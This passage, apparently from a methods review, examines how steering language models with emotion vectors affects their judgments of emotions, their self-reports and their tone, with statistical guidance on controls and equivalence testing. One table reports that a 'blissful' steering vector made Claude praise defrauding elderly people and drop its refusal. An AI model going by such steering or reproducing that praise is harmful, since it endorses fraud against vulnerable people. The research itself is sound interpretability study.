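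The evidence for a shift in the criterion is much stronger than the evidence that sensitivity fell. The unsteered model made no false alarms, so its d′ depends heavily on the correction. If it had wrongly rated one building Red, its d′ would have been 1.03, the same as with fear steering, but fear steering would still have lowered the criterion by about 1.27. The d′ result for the random direction is similarly fragile, since d′ fell by 0.60 with only two more correct Red ratings and two more false alarms.

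Zhou also lowered the probability threshold for a Red rating until the unsteered model gave 38 of them. The model's activations did not change, but d′ fell from 1.52 to 0.53. According to the theory, d′ should stay the same when only the threshold moves, provided the evidence for the two kinds of cases follows normal curves of equal width. That may not be true here, and 65 buildings are too few to measure d′ well, so it is unclear how much of the fall in d′ under fear steering is a real loss of discrimination. A researcher with access to the label probabilities should also report the area under the ROC curve, which covers all possible thresholds.

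Steering the model only while it processed the photographs and wrote its description produced 94.4 percent of the increase in the number of unsafe buildings the model found. Steering only its choice of a rating, with the description held fixed, produced 5.6 percent. A preference for the word "Red" therefore can't explain most of the effect.

Zhou interprets this as a change in perception, but the model was also steered while it wrote the first-stage descriptions. Those descriptions became part of the input for the unsteered second stage, just as a steered reply can influence the model's answer to a later question about the user. The model may have extracted different information from the photographs, or described the same information differently. Adding and subtracting fear both raised the average severity of the damage reported, so the effect was not simply that fear made the descriptions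 more alarming. A researcher could separate the two explanations by steering only while the model processes the photographs and turning steering off before it writes.

This experiment shows that steering can increase correct answers by making the model more likely to give one particular answer. It concerns the safety of buildings, so it does not show that a fear direction shifts the criterion for judging a person's emotions.

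### Changing the reasons for an emotion

Researchers can also try to change a model's judgment of an emotion by changing the factors it depends on. According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions depend on how people evaluate a situation, such as how pleasant it is or who caused it. People tend to feel angry about something unpleasant if someone else caused it and guilty if they caused it themselves. Tak and colleagues tested whether language models have representations of these evaluations that affect which emotion the models infer.

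The writers in their dataset had rated each event on 23 such qualities. For each quality, the researchers trained a linear model at each layer to predict the rating from the activation at the last token, and used that model's weights as the direction for that quality. They then removed the part of each direction that overlapped with the other appraisal directions. At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers, adding the direction for "someone else was responsible" increased the share of "anger" answers, and subtracting it increased the share of "guilt" answers. Adding the direction for pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride" answers.

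This method is less exposed to the emotion-word trap because its directions come from ratings of events, not from emotion labels. Some risk remains, since the appraisal directions still overlapped with the emotion directions in the earlier layers. The overlap faded toward the end of the network, where steering had no effect, so the appraisal directions probably do not act directly on the output words. However, a vector added at layer 9 could still have included some of the emotion direction.

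Other experiments by the same group suggest that the middle layers gather the evidence for the label. The researchers used activation patching in Llama 3.2 1B, copying the output of the attention units from one text to another with a different emotion. This transferred the first text's label mainly at layers 9 to 11. These units were not critical in a control task with similar syntax but no emotion, where the final layers mattered most. This result makes it less likely that the units merely select an answer.

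The steering results don't show whether sensitivity changed. The researchers report the share of all texts that received each label, so an increase in "anger" could include many texts that give no reason for anger. Their account of one combined intervention is also inconsistent. When they steer the model to treat an event as both pleasant and someone else's doing, they report an increase in "pride" but not in "joy" in the main text, and an increase in "joy" in a figure caption.

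### Improving the recognition of disgust and surprise

Shu and colleagues tried to make models judge emotions more accurately, whereas most steering experiments push a model toward one label regardless of the message. They used seven Gemma and Llama models and 9,870 texts with self-reported emotions. Each model had to choose among anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. The researchers selected sparse-autoencoder features whose removal strongly and selectively affected the score for an emotion word, with an average of 251 features per model.

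They first tried multiplying all the selected features for one emotion at a single late layer. This worked well for disgust, but amplifying surprise reduced performance on nearly all emotions. The surprise features were weakly active in some texts about other emotions, so amplifying them could make the model choose "surprise" over the correct answer.

The researchers then learned a separate multiplier for each feature from labeled examples. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses cases of an emotion or applies the label wrongly. The table shows averages over the seven models. The second column is for prompts with a few solved examples, and the third is for steering by adding ordinary emotion vectors.

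| | No intervention | Examples in prompt | Emotion vectors | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Surprise | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| All six emotions | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| All six, EmoEvent dataset | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The first three rows use held-out texts from the main collection, while EmoEvent is a separate dataset not used to learn the multipliers. The gains on EmoEvent were smaller, and ordinary emotion vectors did slightly better than the learned multipliers. On a second outside dataset, the multipliers raised the average F1 from 0.43 to 0.49.

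These results are much better evidence of improved recognition than a success rate for a target label, because a model that answered "disgust" to everything would have a low F1. It is also reasonable to expect multipliers to affect sensitivity, because multiplying a feature has no effect where that feature is inactive, whereas adding a vector changes the activations for every message. Multiplying can therefore widen the gap between texts that activate the disgust features and texts that don't.

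Still, F1 can rise without any change in sensitivity (d′) if a model was using a label too rarely. For example, a model might label 30 of 100 disgusted messages and 10 of 500 other messages "disgust", which gives an F1 of 0.43. If steering raises those counts to 55 and 40, F1 rises to 0.56, but d′ stays at 1.53. Some of the improvement for disgust could come from correcting such a bias, especially since the models tended to answer "anger" instead.

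In a further test, Shu and colleagues removed texts containing words or word pairs strongly associated with one label, and balanced the number of texts for each emotion. Without retraining, the multipliers raised the average F1 on the remaining texts from 0.54 to 0.65. The models were therefore not relying only on the removed words, and the gain did not depend on some emotions being more common in the test. But balancing the texts does not remove a model's bias against answering "disgust", so this test can't separate better discrimination from a better-placed criterion.

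A researcher could test whether steering improved the model's recognition of emotions by leaving the activations unchanged and learning six constants from the same training examples, one to add to the score for each emotion word. These constants can correct a preference for or against a label, but they can't add information about a message. If they raised F1 as much as the multipliers did, better recognition would not be needed to explain the multipliers' gain.

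## Comparing the two effects at the same steering strength

Suppose steering with a sadness direction makes significantly more replies sound sad, but the change in how often the model labels users "sad" is not statistically significant. These results alone don't show that the direction affects tone but not judgment, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other (Gelman, 2005, *The difference*). *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives the example of two groups of 20 people in which two variables have almost the same relationship, yet the correlation is significant in only one group. It advises researchers to compare the two effects in a single test.

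Neuropsychologists follow a similar rule when a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* counts this as a dissociation only if the gap between the patient's two scores is also larger than the gap expected in healthy people.

Comparing tone and judgment directly is not enough, because the two measures may differ in sensitivity. Steering has many chances to show an effect in a reply but only one in a one-word label. Suppose a rater calls a 100-word reply sad if it contains at least one mournful word, and steering raises the chance of such a word at each position from 0.1 to 1 percent. If the positions are independent, the share of sad-sounding replies rises from 10 to 63 percent. The same increase in the probability of the label "sad" would change fewer than 4 labels in 400.

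The researcher can make the judgment test more sensitive by recording the gap between the logit for "sad" and the highest logit among the other labels. If the gap narrows but the labels stay the same, steering is affecting the logits, but not enough to change the answer. The researcher still needs the controls for a preference for the word "sad".

One measure may also be near its ceiling. If the unsteered model labels 97 percent of the test messages "sad", steering toward sadness can add at most 3 percentage points. The test therefore needs messages whose labels can shift either way.

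Finally, the steering may be strong enough to change tone but too weak to change judgment.

### How strength changes the kind of effect

Sofroniew and colleagues collected activity descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that show how an effect can change with steering strength. The table shows the "blissful" replies about fraud next to "hostile" replies about a harmless activity.

| Strength | "Blissful" vector, defrauding elderly people | "Hostile" vector, explaining science simply |
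|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The model refuses and offers help with financial planning or scam protection | The model describes the activity normally |
| 0.3 | The model calls the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity" | The model says "you're exposing your own ignorance and insecurity" |
| 0.5 | The model celebrates making someone's day brighter and doesn't mention fraud | The model insults the reader and doesn't mention science |

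At a steering strength of 0.1, little changes. At 0.3, the model still describes the right activity, but with the steered emotion. At 0.5, the emotion remains, but the description begins to lose the activity. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that steering this strong may confuse the model or degrade its perception of the input.

The effect also depends on the vector. At a strength of 0.3 with the "hostile" vector, the model still refused to help with fraud, but more harshly, warning of serious legal consequences. This vector seems to have changed only the model's tone, whereas the "blissful" vector also changed its evaluation of the activity. These are single replies, so they show what can happen at each strength but not how often.

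The preference experiment also used a strength of 0.5, so some of the rise in Elo scores under the "blissful" vector may have occurred because the model no longer processed what the activities were.

### Measuring both outcomes over a range of strengths

Testing several strengths is necessary because an effect can disappear as the strength increases. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed this mathematically in a simplified language model. Steering at strength s adds s·m(w) to the logit of each word w, where m(w) measures how much the direction favors that word. The probability of the word then becomes:

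p(w | s) ∝ p(w)·exp(s·m(w))

As steering strength increases, a word becomes more likely as long as its m(w) is above the average for all words, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises as probability shifts to the words with the highest m(w), so most words become more likely up to some strength and less likely beyond it.

Suppose the model can answer "happy", "sad" or "heartbroken", with probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent and m values of 0, 1 and 2. As s increases, the probability of "sad" rises to 23 percent at s = 1.9, then falls to 7 percent at s = 4. By then, the probability of "heartbroken" has reached 92 percent. A researcher who tested only s = 4 and counted only "sad" would find almost no change.

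The analysis assumes that each word belongs to a single concept and that the model has learned its training data perfectly, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven real language models. In their theory, the steering strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the context. Writing a reply and naming the user's emotion are different contexts, so the effects on tone and judgment may peak at different strengths even with the same steering direction.

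The best strength may also depend on the starting point. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested eight strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers and found it easier to steer calm text toward a storm than stormy text toward calm. Making happy messages seem sad may likewise require a different strength than making sad messages seem happy.

The researcher should therefore plot tone and judgment at the same series of steering strengths, keeping the direction, layers and tokens the same. The invented results below are for two models whose tone and coherence change identically under steering.

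| Strength | Sad-sounding replies | "Sad" labels, model A | "Sad" labels, model B | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% | 20% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 21% | 20% | 20% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 22% | 22% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 88% | 23% | 41% | 92% |
| 0.20 | 93% | 41% | 78% | 55% |

At a steering strength of 0.05, the direction changes tone in both models and barely changes their judgment of other people's emotions. At 0.10, it also changes model B's emotion labels, so it no longer affects only tone in that model.

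#### Setting the coherence limit in advance

At 0.20, the labels change in both models, but nearly half of the replies are incoherent, so the change could just mean that the models no longer process the messages properly.

Strong steering often makes text less coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting for the same traits. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, steering the middle layers at high strength moved the text most effectively between calm and storm, but coherence fell as strength increased.

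The researcher needs to set the coherence limit before she sees the labels, because the choice can determine her conclusion. If she requires 90 percent of replies to be coherent, she would conclude that the direction affects both tone and judgment in model B. If she requires 95 percent, she would exclude the 0.10 row and conclude that the direction affects only tone.

The judgment test should require a minimum accuracy on factual questions about the message, as well as coherent replies. A steered model can answer "sad" in perfect English even when it can no longer interpret the message correctly.

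The same strength can also degrade the output more with one direction than with another. Kuli used held-out sentences to choose a strength of 0.30 for the speech model Moshi, because at higher strengths intelligibility fell faster than the emotion improved. At 0.30, the surprise direction garbled the speech much more than the anger direction.

### Positive controls and random directions

A flat judgment curve is informative only if the test can detect a change in judgment. The researcher can check this by rewriting the messages so that the same events upset the writers, then having the unsteered model label them. If it doesn't label more of them "sad", the test is too insensitive to show that steering has no effect on judgment. For tone, she can tell the unsteered model to reply sadly and check whether the raters notice.

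These positive controls also put the two outcomes on a comparable scale. Kuli divided each steered emotion score by the average score for real recordings of that emotion. For sadness, steering reached 145 percent of this benchmark when Moshi spoke prescribed sentences but only 70 percent when it replied in its own words. The figures for anger and surprise hardly differed between the two settings. Both settings used the same directions and strength, so equal strength does not guarantee an equal effect on two tasks.

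Rewriting the messages shows that the labels can change, but steering might still be unable to change them. The researcher should therefore also look for a direction that changes the labels at the same steering strength, such as one built from the other speaker's emotion.

Adding random directions of the same norm at the same layers and tokens shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the activations. Kuli tested four random directions, which gave average happiness scores between 0.159 and 0.237, compared with 0.181 for unsteered speech. An emotion direction that raised the score by 0.05 would therefore still be within the range of the random directions.

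Four random directions are too few for a formal test. If the emotion direction were no different from the random ones, it would still have a one in five chance of showing the largest effect. With 19 random directions, that chance falls to one in 20, the usual 5 percent threshold. A direction for something unrelated to emotion, such as formality, is a more demanding control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little in common with any particular feature the model uses.

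### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests a sadness direction at a strength of 0.05 on 400 messages from users with various emotions. Before starting, she decides that a rise or fall of less than 5 percentage points in the share of messages labeled "sad" would be too small to matter.

Steering raises the share of sad-sounding replies from 12 percent (48 replies) to 70 percent (280 replies). The standard error of this 58-point increase is at most 3.5 points, so the effect on tone is clear.

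The number of messages the model labels "sad" rises from 80 to 88. Since the model labeled the same messages twice, the researcher can count how many labels changed.

| | Labeled "sad" with steering | Another label with steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeled "sad" without steering** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| **Another label without steering** | 12 | 308 | 320 |
| **Total** | 88 | 312 | 400 |

Twelve labels switched to "sad" and four switched away from it:

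difference = (12 − 4) / 400 = 2.0 percentage points

standard error = √(12 + 4 − (12 − 4)²/400) / 400 ≈ 1.0 point

90% interval = 2.0 ± 1.645 × 1.0 ≈ 0.4 to 3.6 points

#### What the p-value shows

The McNemar test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the 16 messages whose label switched. If steering had no overall tendency to add or remove "sad" labels, each switch would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would then be 0.077, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

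But this p-value comes from the exact version of the test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At a nominal 5 percent level, the exact test gave a false positive only 2.0 percent of the time on average. They recommend other versions, including the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, and the asymptotic test, which uses a normal approximation. On these data, the mid-p test gives 0.049 and the asymptotic test gives 0.046, so the 16 switches are significant at the 5 percent level under both of these tests but not under the exact test.

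#### What the equivalence test shows

The researcher wants to know whether the change is small enough to ignore, and a test against zero doesn't answer that question. The standard method is an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. It consists of two one-sided tests. The first asks whether the data rule out a decrease of 5 points or more, and the second asks whether they rule out an increase of 5 points or more:

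(2.0 + 5) / 1.0 ≈ 7.0

(2.0 − 5) / 1.0 ≈ −3.0

Each result must be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero in the right direction, and both are. The larger of the two p-values is about 0.001. Checking whether the whole 90 percent interval lies between −5 and 5 gives the same answer. The interval is 90 percent because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent error rate.

The data therefore support the conclusion that steering at this strength did not change the frequency of "sad" labels enough to matter. The nonsignificant p-value alone would not have supported that conclusion. If the researcher uses the mid-p test instead, the change is statistically different from zero but still too small to matter, which is one of the four possible outcomes that Lakens describes.

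A smaller experiment shows why a high p-value is poor evidence of no effect. With 100 messages, three switches to "sad" and one switch away from it, the increase is again 2.0 points. The exact p-value rises to 0.63, but the 90 percent interval widens to roughly −1.3 to 5.3 points, so the data no longer rule out a 5-point increase.

#### Choosing the margin and the sample size

With a margin of ±3 points, the 400 messages would not have been enough, since the interval extends to 3.6. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could always pick one wide enough to contain the interval. Lakens's *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* cites a 1954 proposal by Hodges and Lehmann to base the margin on the smallest difference of practical interest. For a support chatbot, that difference depends on how many users the developer would accept the model labeling differently.

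If researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that they have enough data to detect. This is feasible, but it gives smaller experiments wider margins, so two papers that both report "no effect" could be ruling out changes of very different sizes.

The sample size also depends on how many labels switch. If a researcher expects no net change and wants an 80 percent chance of passing a ±5-point test, she needs about 140 messages when 4 percent of labels switch and about 685 when 20 percent switch. These figures come from adapting Lakens's formula to yes-or-no labels.

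She can't reach these numbers by generating several replies to each message. Five replies to each of 400 messages give 2,000 replies, but replies to the same message are not independent. Treating them as independent is an error that Makin and Orban de Xivry call inflating the units of analysis.

#### What a small net change can hide

If 40 labels had switched to "sad" and 32 had switched away, the net increase would still be 2.0 points, but steering would have changed the model's judgment of 72 users. The interval would widen to about −1.5 to 5.5 points. In a large enough experiment, the result could pass the equivalence test even if labels switched this often, so the researcher should report switches in both directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, the fraction of test items on which steering reduces the model's preference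 for the intended answer.

Equal numbers of switches can also combine with a change in sensitivity, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate need their own margins.

The positive controls provide a scale for comparing the two effects. Suppose telling the unsteered model to reply sadly raises the share of sad-sounding replies from 12 to 90 percent, and rewriting the messages raises the share of "sad" labels from 20 to 70 percent. Steering's 58-point effect on tone is then 74 percent of the control's 78-point effect, and its 2-point effect on judgment is 4 percent of the control's 50-point effect. The researcher can calculate an interval for the difference between these percentages by repeatedly resampling the 400 messages. She now has evidence that steering affects tone much more than judgment, and that the labels stayed nearly the same even though the test could have detected a change.

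### What a double dissociation requires

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation is a pair of injuries with opposite effects. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. The equivalent in steering is one intervention that changes only tone and another that changes only judgment. The invented results below are for two sadness directions applied at the same strength to the same layers and tokens.

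| Direction built from | Change in sad-sounding replies | Change in "sad" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | +58 points | +2 points |
| The other speaker's emotion | +3 points | +30 points |

A single quantity, such as the overall amount of sadness in the activations, can't explain both results if increasing it never reduces either outcome. The story direction produces more sad-sounding replies, so it would have to increase the quantity more than the other direction does. It should then produce at least as many "sad" labels, but it produces 28 points fewer.

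This argument doesn't require either small effect to be zero. In *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, Schmidt and Biafora (2023) define a double dissociation as this kind of opposite movement, with one measure rising between conditions while the other falls. They argue that this makes it stronger than a simple dissociation, which requires one measure to show no effect.

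A claim that each direction changes only one outcome needs more evidence. A reasonable standard has two parts:

1. The story direction changes tone significantly more than the other direction does, and the other direction changes judgment significantly more than the story direction does.
2. Each direction's small effect passes an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

Even then, the argument against a single quantity fails if an outcome rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, as the probability of "sad" did in the three-word example. The strength curves show whether both outcomes are still rising at the strength used for the comparison.

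It also fails if the researcher is wrong about which way an outcome should move. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that reversing one measure turns a dissociation into an association. This is a risk with tone, because a model that judges a user to be sadder may reply more cheerfully to comfort her. More "sad" labels and fewer sad-sounding replies could then have one cause. The paper describes Dunn and Kirsner's remedy, which is to find one condition in which the two measures move together and another in which they move in opposite directions. No single quantity with a consistent effect on each measure could produce both patterns.

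A language model could show a double dissociation between tone and judgment even if the two steering directions act on overlapping sets of features, so the result does not show that the model has a separate module for each. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that critics have long disputed the assumption of modularity behind such inferences in neuropsychology.

### What to report

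A paper that claims a one-sided effect or a double dissociation should include:

- the direction, layers and tokens, and whether steering covered the message, the answer or both, as in the four-cell design;
- the strength at each layer as a fraction of the activation norm, and the number of steered layers, since Diallo and colleagues note that the effect of a given strength setting depends strongly on that number;
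- tone and judgment at every strength tested, including negative strengths;
- the coherence limit, the results of the factual check, and when the researchers set the limit;
- the result of a positive control for each outcome;
- the number of random directions and the range of their effects on both outcomes;
- the number of labels that switched in each direction, along with sensitivity and label bias;
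- the equivalence margin, the reason for choosing it, and the 90 percent interval;
- the number of independent messages, and whether the researchers chose the strength using different ones.

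## Experiments that asked about the model and about someone else

No published experiment appears to meet that whole standard. In the two that come closest, researchers added the same emotion vectors and then asked about both the model and someone else. One used text and the other used photographs of faces. Neither scored the tone of the replies, so both compare the model's judgment of someone else with its self-report.

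### "He feels" and "I feel"

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 "How does he feel?" and "How do you feel?", and began its answers with "He feels" and "I feel". In both cases they added each of 12 emotion vectors, built from stories, and measured how the log-probability of the 12 matching emotion words changed. For the "He feels" answer, they used a strength of 0.5 and steered only the answer's tokens, up to and including those two words.

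After "He feels", each vector made its own word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. After "I feel", each vector again made its own word more likely. The researchers write in the main text that related words became more likely too. For example, the "desperate" vector also made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely. But in a figure caption, they write that the other words showed "almost no change". Both descriptions could be true if the caption refers to an average, because increases for related words could offset decreases for unrelated ones.

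The same change in the logits can make steering seem to produce a precise emotion for "he" and a vaguer one for the model itself, if the emotion words start with different probabilities in the two cases. Suppose a sadness vector adds 3 to the logit for "sad", 0.5 to the logit for "afraid" and nothing to the others. The starting probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | After "He feels" | After "I feel" |
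|---|---|---|
| "sad" | 20% → 81% | 1% → 17% |
| "afraid" | 20% → 7% | 1% → 1.4% |
| All other words | 60% → 12% | 98% → 82% |

After "He feels", raising the probability of "sad" lowers the probability of "afraid". After "I feel", almost all of the probability starts on other words, so "sad" and "afraid" can both rise. Without steering, Claude described the man as "frustrated and defeated" but itself as "engaged and attentive", which suggests that the real starting probabilities differed in this way.

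A fairer comparison would use the difference in log-probability between two emotion words. In the example, the difference between "sad" and "afraid" grows by 2.5 in both columns, because the probability of the other words cancels out.

#### What the model wrote next

The researchers also let the model continue its answers. The table shows how some of the continuations began, with one sample for each vector.

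| Vector | "He feels …" | "I feel …" |
|---|---|---|
| None | "frustrated and defeated" | "engaged and attentive right now" |
| Happy | "absolutely elated and joyful!" | "quite content at the moment!" |
| Angry | "angry" | "like I'm functioning properly right now" |
| Desperate | "desperate and hopeless" | "like I'm functional and responsive right now" |
| Guilty | "ashamed and guilty" | "attentive and ready to help" |
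| Sad | "very small and alone" | "like I'm supposed to answer this simply, but I'm not sure how" |

The self-reports shifted less than the answers about "he". When steered with the six unpleasant vectors (desperate, angry, guilty, sad, afraid and nervous), the model never said it felt the matching emotion. It often expressed uncertainty about whether it felt anything, but it also did that without steering. A vector can therefore make "I feel angry" many times more likely and still leave it an unlikely answer.

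*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) used a stricter measure of self-report. Qwen2.5 models chose their current emotional state from six emotions and "neutral", listed in shuffled order. The researchers steered one layer at a time and checked whether the target emotion became the most probable label. Even at the best of eight steering strengths, it did so at only 29 of 88 layers for happiness, 19 for sadness and 7 for fear.

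#### Nobody for "he" to refer to

The main limitation of the "He feels" test is that the prompt doesn't describe any man, so there is no correct answer from which to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Like the question about the courier with no stated emotion, it is a useful control for label bias but can't replace a test on people whose emotions are known.

The result could be word completion, because the researchers steered the token from which the model predicts the emotion word, and the vectors directly make such words more likely. The reasons the model gave for its answers do not rule this out. With the "angry" vector, it described clenched fists and bared teeth, and with the "desperate" vector, a man who had called 58 times. But the unsteered model also invented a man, with a slumped posture and his hands in his hair, and it would probably invent clenched fists too once the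 word "angry" was in its answer. A researcher could check this by starting the unsteered model's answer with "He feels angry" and letting it continue.

The "I feel" test has a different limitation. It measures self-report, not tone. The sad continuation later mentions "the weight of trying to answer truthfully", which a rater might find mournful even though the model never calls itself sad.

A third prompt, "What just happened?", comes closer to testing tone. The researchers used it to check whether the vectors carried over events from the stories used to build them. With each of the 12 vectors, the model replied that it lacked context or information, and it invented no events. The tone changed only a little. The "happy" vector added exclamation marks, and the "angry" vector led the model to write "THIS" in capitals.

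At the same steering strength, the answers about "he" changed completely and the replies to a neutral question barely changed. This is weak evidence that steering affected only the model's judgment, because the researchers printed one reply per vector and did not rate its tone. The prompts also differ in how easily steering can change the response, since "He feels" calls for an emotion word and the natural reply to "What just happened?" is to ask for more information.

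### Changing the emotion a model assigns to a face

Each photograph in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* shows a person with a known emotion label, which the "He feels" prompt lacks. The researchers built vectors for six emotions from labeled faces, using much the same method as Sofroniew and colleagues but averaging over image tokens. They then added each vector at every image token of new photographs, about two-thirds of the way through the model and at a strength of 0.5.

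The main test used photographs that the model had labeled correctly in a separate run. In Qwen3-VL, on 283 faces from the AffectNet collection, steering raised the log-probability of the injected emotion by an average of 4.96 and lowered those of the other five emotions by an average of 1.43. Random vectors of the same size changed these log-probabilities by less than 0.25. The pattern was the same but weaker in InternVL3.5 (+2.19 and −0.52) and Ministral-3 (+1.29 and −0.19).

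An increase of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140. If the model initially gives "disgust" a probability of 0.01 percent, this raises it to only 1.4 percent, and the label stays the same. Steering toward disgust produced that label on only 32 of 3,500 photographs. Steering with each of the other five vectors produced the matching label on 14 to 60 percent of the photographs tested.

#### Questions about gender and danger

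The researchers also counted how often steering changed Qwen3-VL's prediction, whether or not the new label was the injected emotion. In another collection of face photographs, RAF-DB, steering changed the emotion prediction for 47 percent of photographs, averaged over the six vectors. The rate ranged from 13 percent for disgust to 79 percent for anger. When the researchers asked about the person's gender instead, steering changed only 2 percent of predictions.

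The gender result is good evidence that steering did not stop the model from processing the photographs. But it can't rule out a preference for the injected emotion word, because emotion words don't answer a question about gender.

A question with the answers "safe" and "dangerous" is more useful here. The table shows the change in the log-odds of "safe", so a negative number means the model moved toward "dangerous".

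| Injected emotion | AffectNet | RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −1.42 | −2.60 |
| Fear | −1.13 | −1.98 |
| Happiness | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Surprise | +0.51 | +0.83 |
| Sadness | −0.30 | +0.52 |
| Disgust | −0.31 | +0.18 |

Adding the anger vector cut the odds of "safe" to about a quarter of their original value on AffectNet and to about 7 percent on RAF-DB. Subtracting the anger, fear or happiness vector had the opposite effect from adding it. A preference for the word "angry" can't explain these results. But the anger vector might also favor the word "dangerous", and a model can judge someone dangerous without judging that person angry. For sadness and disgust, the direction of the effect depended on the collection.

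#### Steering the photograph or the answer

The researchers also changed which tokens they steered. This is close to the four-cell design but covers only judgment. The results below are for Qwen3-VL on AffectNet. The last column subtracts the change for the other emotions from the change for the injected one.

| Tokens steered | Injected emotion | Other emotions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | +4.96 | −1.43 | 6.39 |
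| Question | +2.27 | +0.13 | 2.14 |
| Opening of the answer | +4.73 | −1.95 | 6.68 |
| All of these | +5.55 | −5.57 | 11.12 |

Steering the opening of the answer changed the label about as much as steering the photograph did, even though it left the model's stored record of the face intact. A change in the label therefore does not by itself show that the model processed the face differently.

The image-token result is harder to explain as word completion, because the vector can reach the answer only through attention. The effect of depth fits this account. On RAF-DB, steering the image tokens raised the injected emotion by 5.34 at layer 24 of 36, but by only 1.19 at layer 31, where few layers remained to carry the information forward. Still, attention could have carried a general signal of anger to the answer without changing how the model represented the face.

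When Qwen3-VL explained its steered labels, it often cited visual details. It described one child as uncomfortable or irritated without steering, but with the happiness vector it called the same child happy and described lips "curved upwards in a clear, gentle smile". The researchers selected such examples to show that the explanations matched the injected emotion.

Such details don't prove that the model perceived a smile. Claude described the clenched fists of a man who did not exist, so a model can invent details that fit a label. A better test would be to ask, in a separate branch and without mentioning emotion, whether the corners of the child's mouth point up or down. If that answer also changed, the steering would have affected more than the emotion label.

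#### Story vectors worked on photographs

The researchers repeated the main test with vectors built from stories that Qwen3-VL had written. On AffectNet, these vectors raised the injected emotion by 4.77 and lowered the others by 1.09, almost as much as the vectors built from faces. The average cosine between the two kinds of vector for the same emotion was only 0.25.

A story vector can therefore change how a model labels someone else's emotion, at least when a researcher adds it to a picture of that person. Qwen3-VL's story and face vectors had similar effects despite their low cosine, so a low cosine doesn't prove that two vectors have different functions. Claude's present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly orthogonal, which suggests that they have different functions, but only steering with both could show whether they do.

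### The depicted person, the assistant and an absent third party

In an appendix, the researchers compare Qwen3-VL's answers about the person in the photograph, about the assistant, and about a third party not in the photograph. The table shows the changes in log-probability at a strength of 0.5.

| Whose emotion | AffectNet, injected emotion | AffectNet, other emotions | RAF-DB, injected emotion | RAF-DB, other emotions |
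|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depicted person | +2.37 | −0.83 | +2.63 | −1.10 |
| Assistant | +1.61 | −0.44 | +1.78 | −0.53 |
| Absent third party | +1.63 | −0.38 | +1.91 | −0.60 |

On AffectNet, the injected emotion rose 69 percent as much for the absent person as for the depicted person, and on RAF-DB it rose 73 percent as much. These results lie between two predictions. If steering had changed only how the model interpreted the face, the answers about the absent person should have stayed nearly the same. If it had only made an emotion word more likely, the three rows should have been about equal.

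These percentages could be misleading if the emotion words started with different probabilities for the three questions, as in the "He feels" example. Subtracting the change for the other emotions from the change for the injected one removes that problem. The difference on AffectNet is 3.20 for the depicted person, 2.05 for the assistant and 2.01 for the absent person, and on RAF-DB it is 3.73, 2.31 and 2.51.

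By this measure, roughly a third of the effect depends on asking about the person in the photograph, which is evidence that steering affected the model's judgment of that person in particular. The rest is a general effect, which this calculation assumes is equally large for all three questions.

The general part could come from an inference rather than a preference for a word. A model that reads an angry face may infer that other people nearby are angry too, or treat the whole conversation as hostile. The researchers could test this by asking all three questions with answers that contain no emotion words, as they did with "safe" and "dangerous".

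The results show no evidence of an effect specific to the assistant. On AffectNet, the injected emotion rose by 1.61 for the assistant and by 1.63 for someone the model had no information about.

In the experiment in Claude, the man in "How does he feel?" corresponds to the absent third party, because no one describes him, and "I" corresponds to the assistant. The paired prompts include no one who corresponds to the depicted person, whose emotion the model could judge correctly or incorrectly.

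The appendix results need replication because they come from one model and have no confidence intervals. The rise of 2.37 for the depicted person is less than half of the 4.96 in the main test, although the vectors, strength and steered tokens were the same. The wording of the question or the choice of photographs may therefore matter a great deal. Adding the vectors to the photograph may also bias the results toward the person shown. Steering the opening of the answer instead might make the three rows more alike.

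### What the open-model replications tested

Researchers can't inspect Claude's activations without access to the model, so replications in open models are important. Two such replications rebuilt all 171 emotion vectors and tested steering, but neither repeated the paired prompts.

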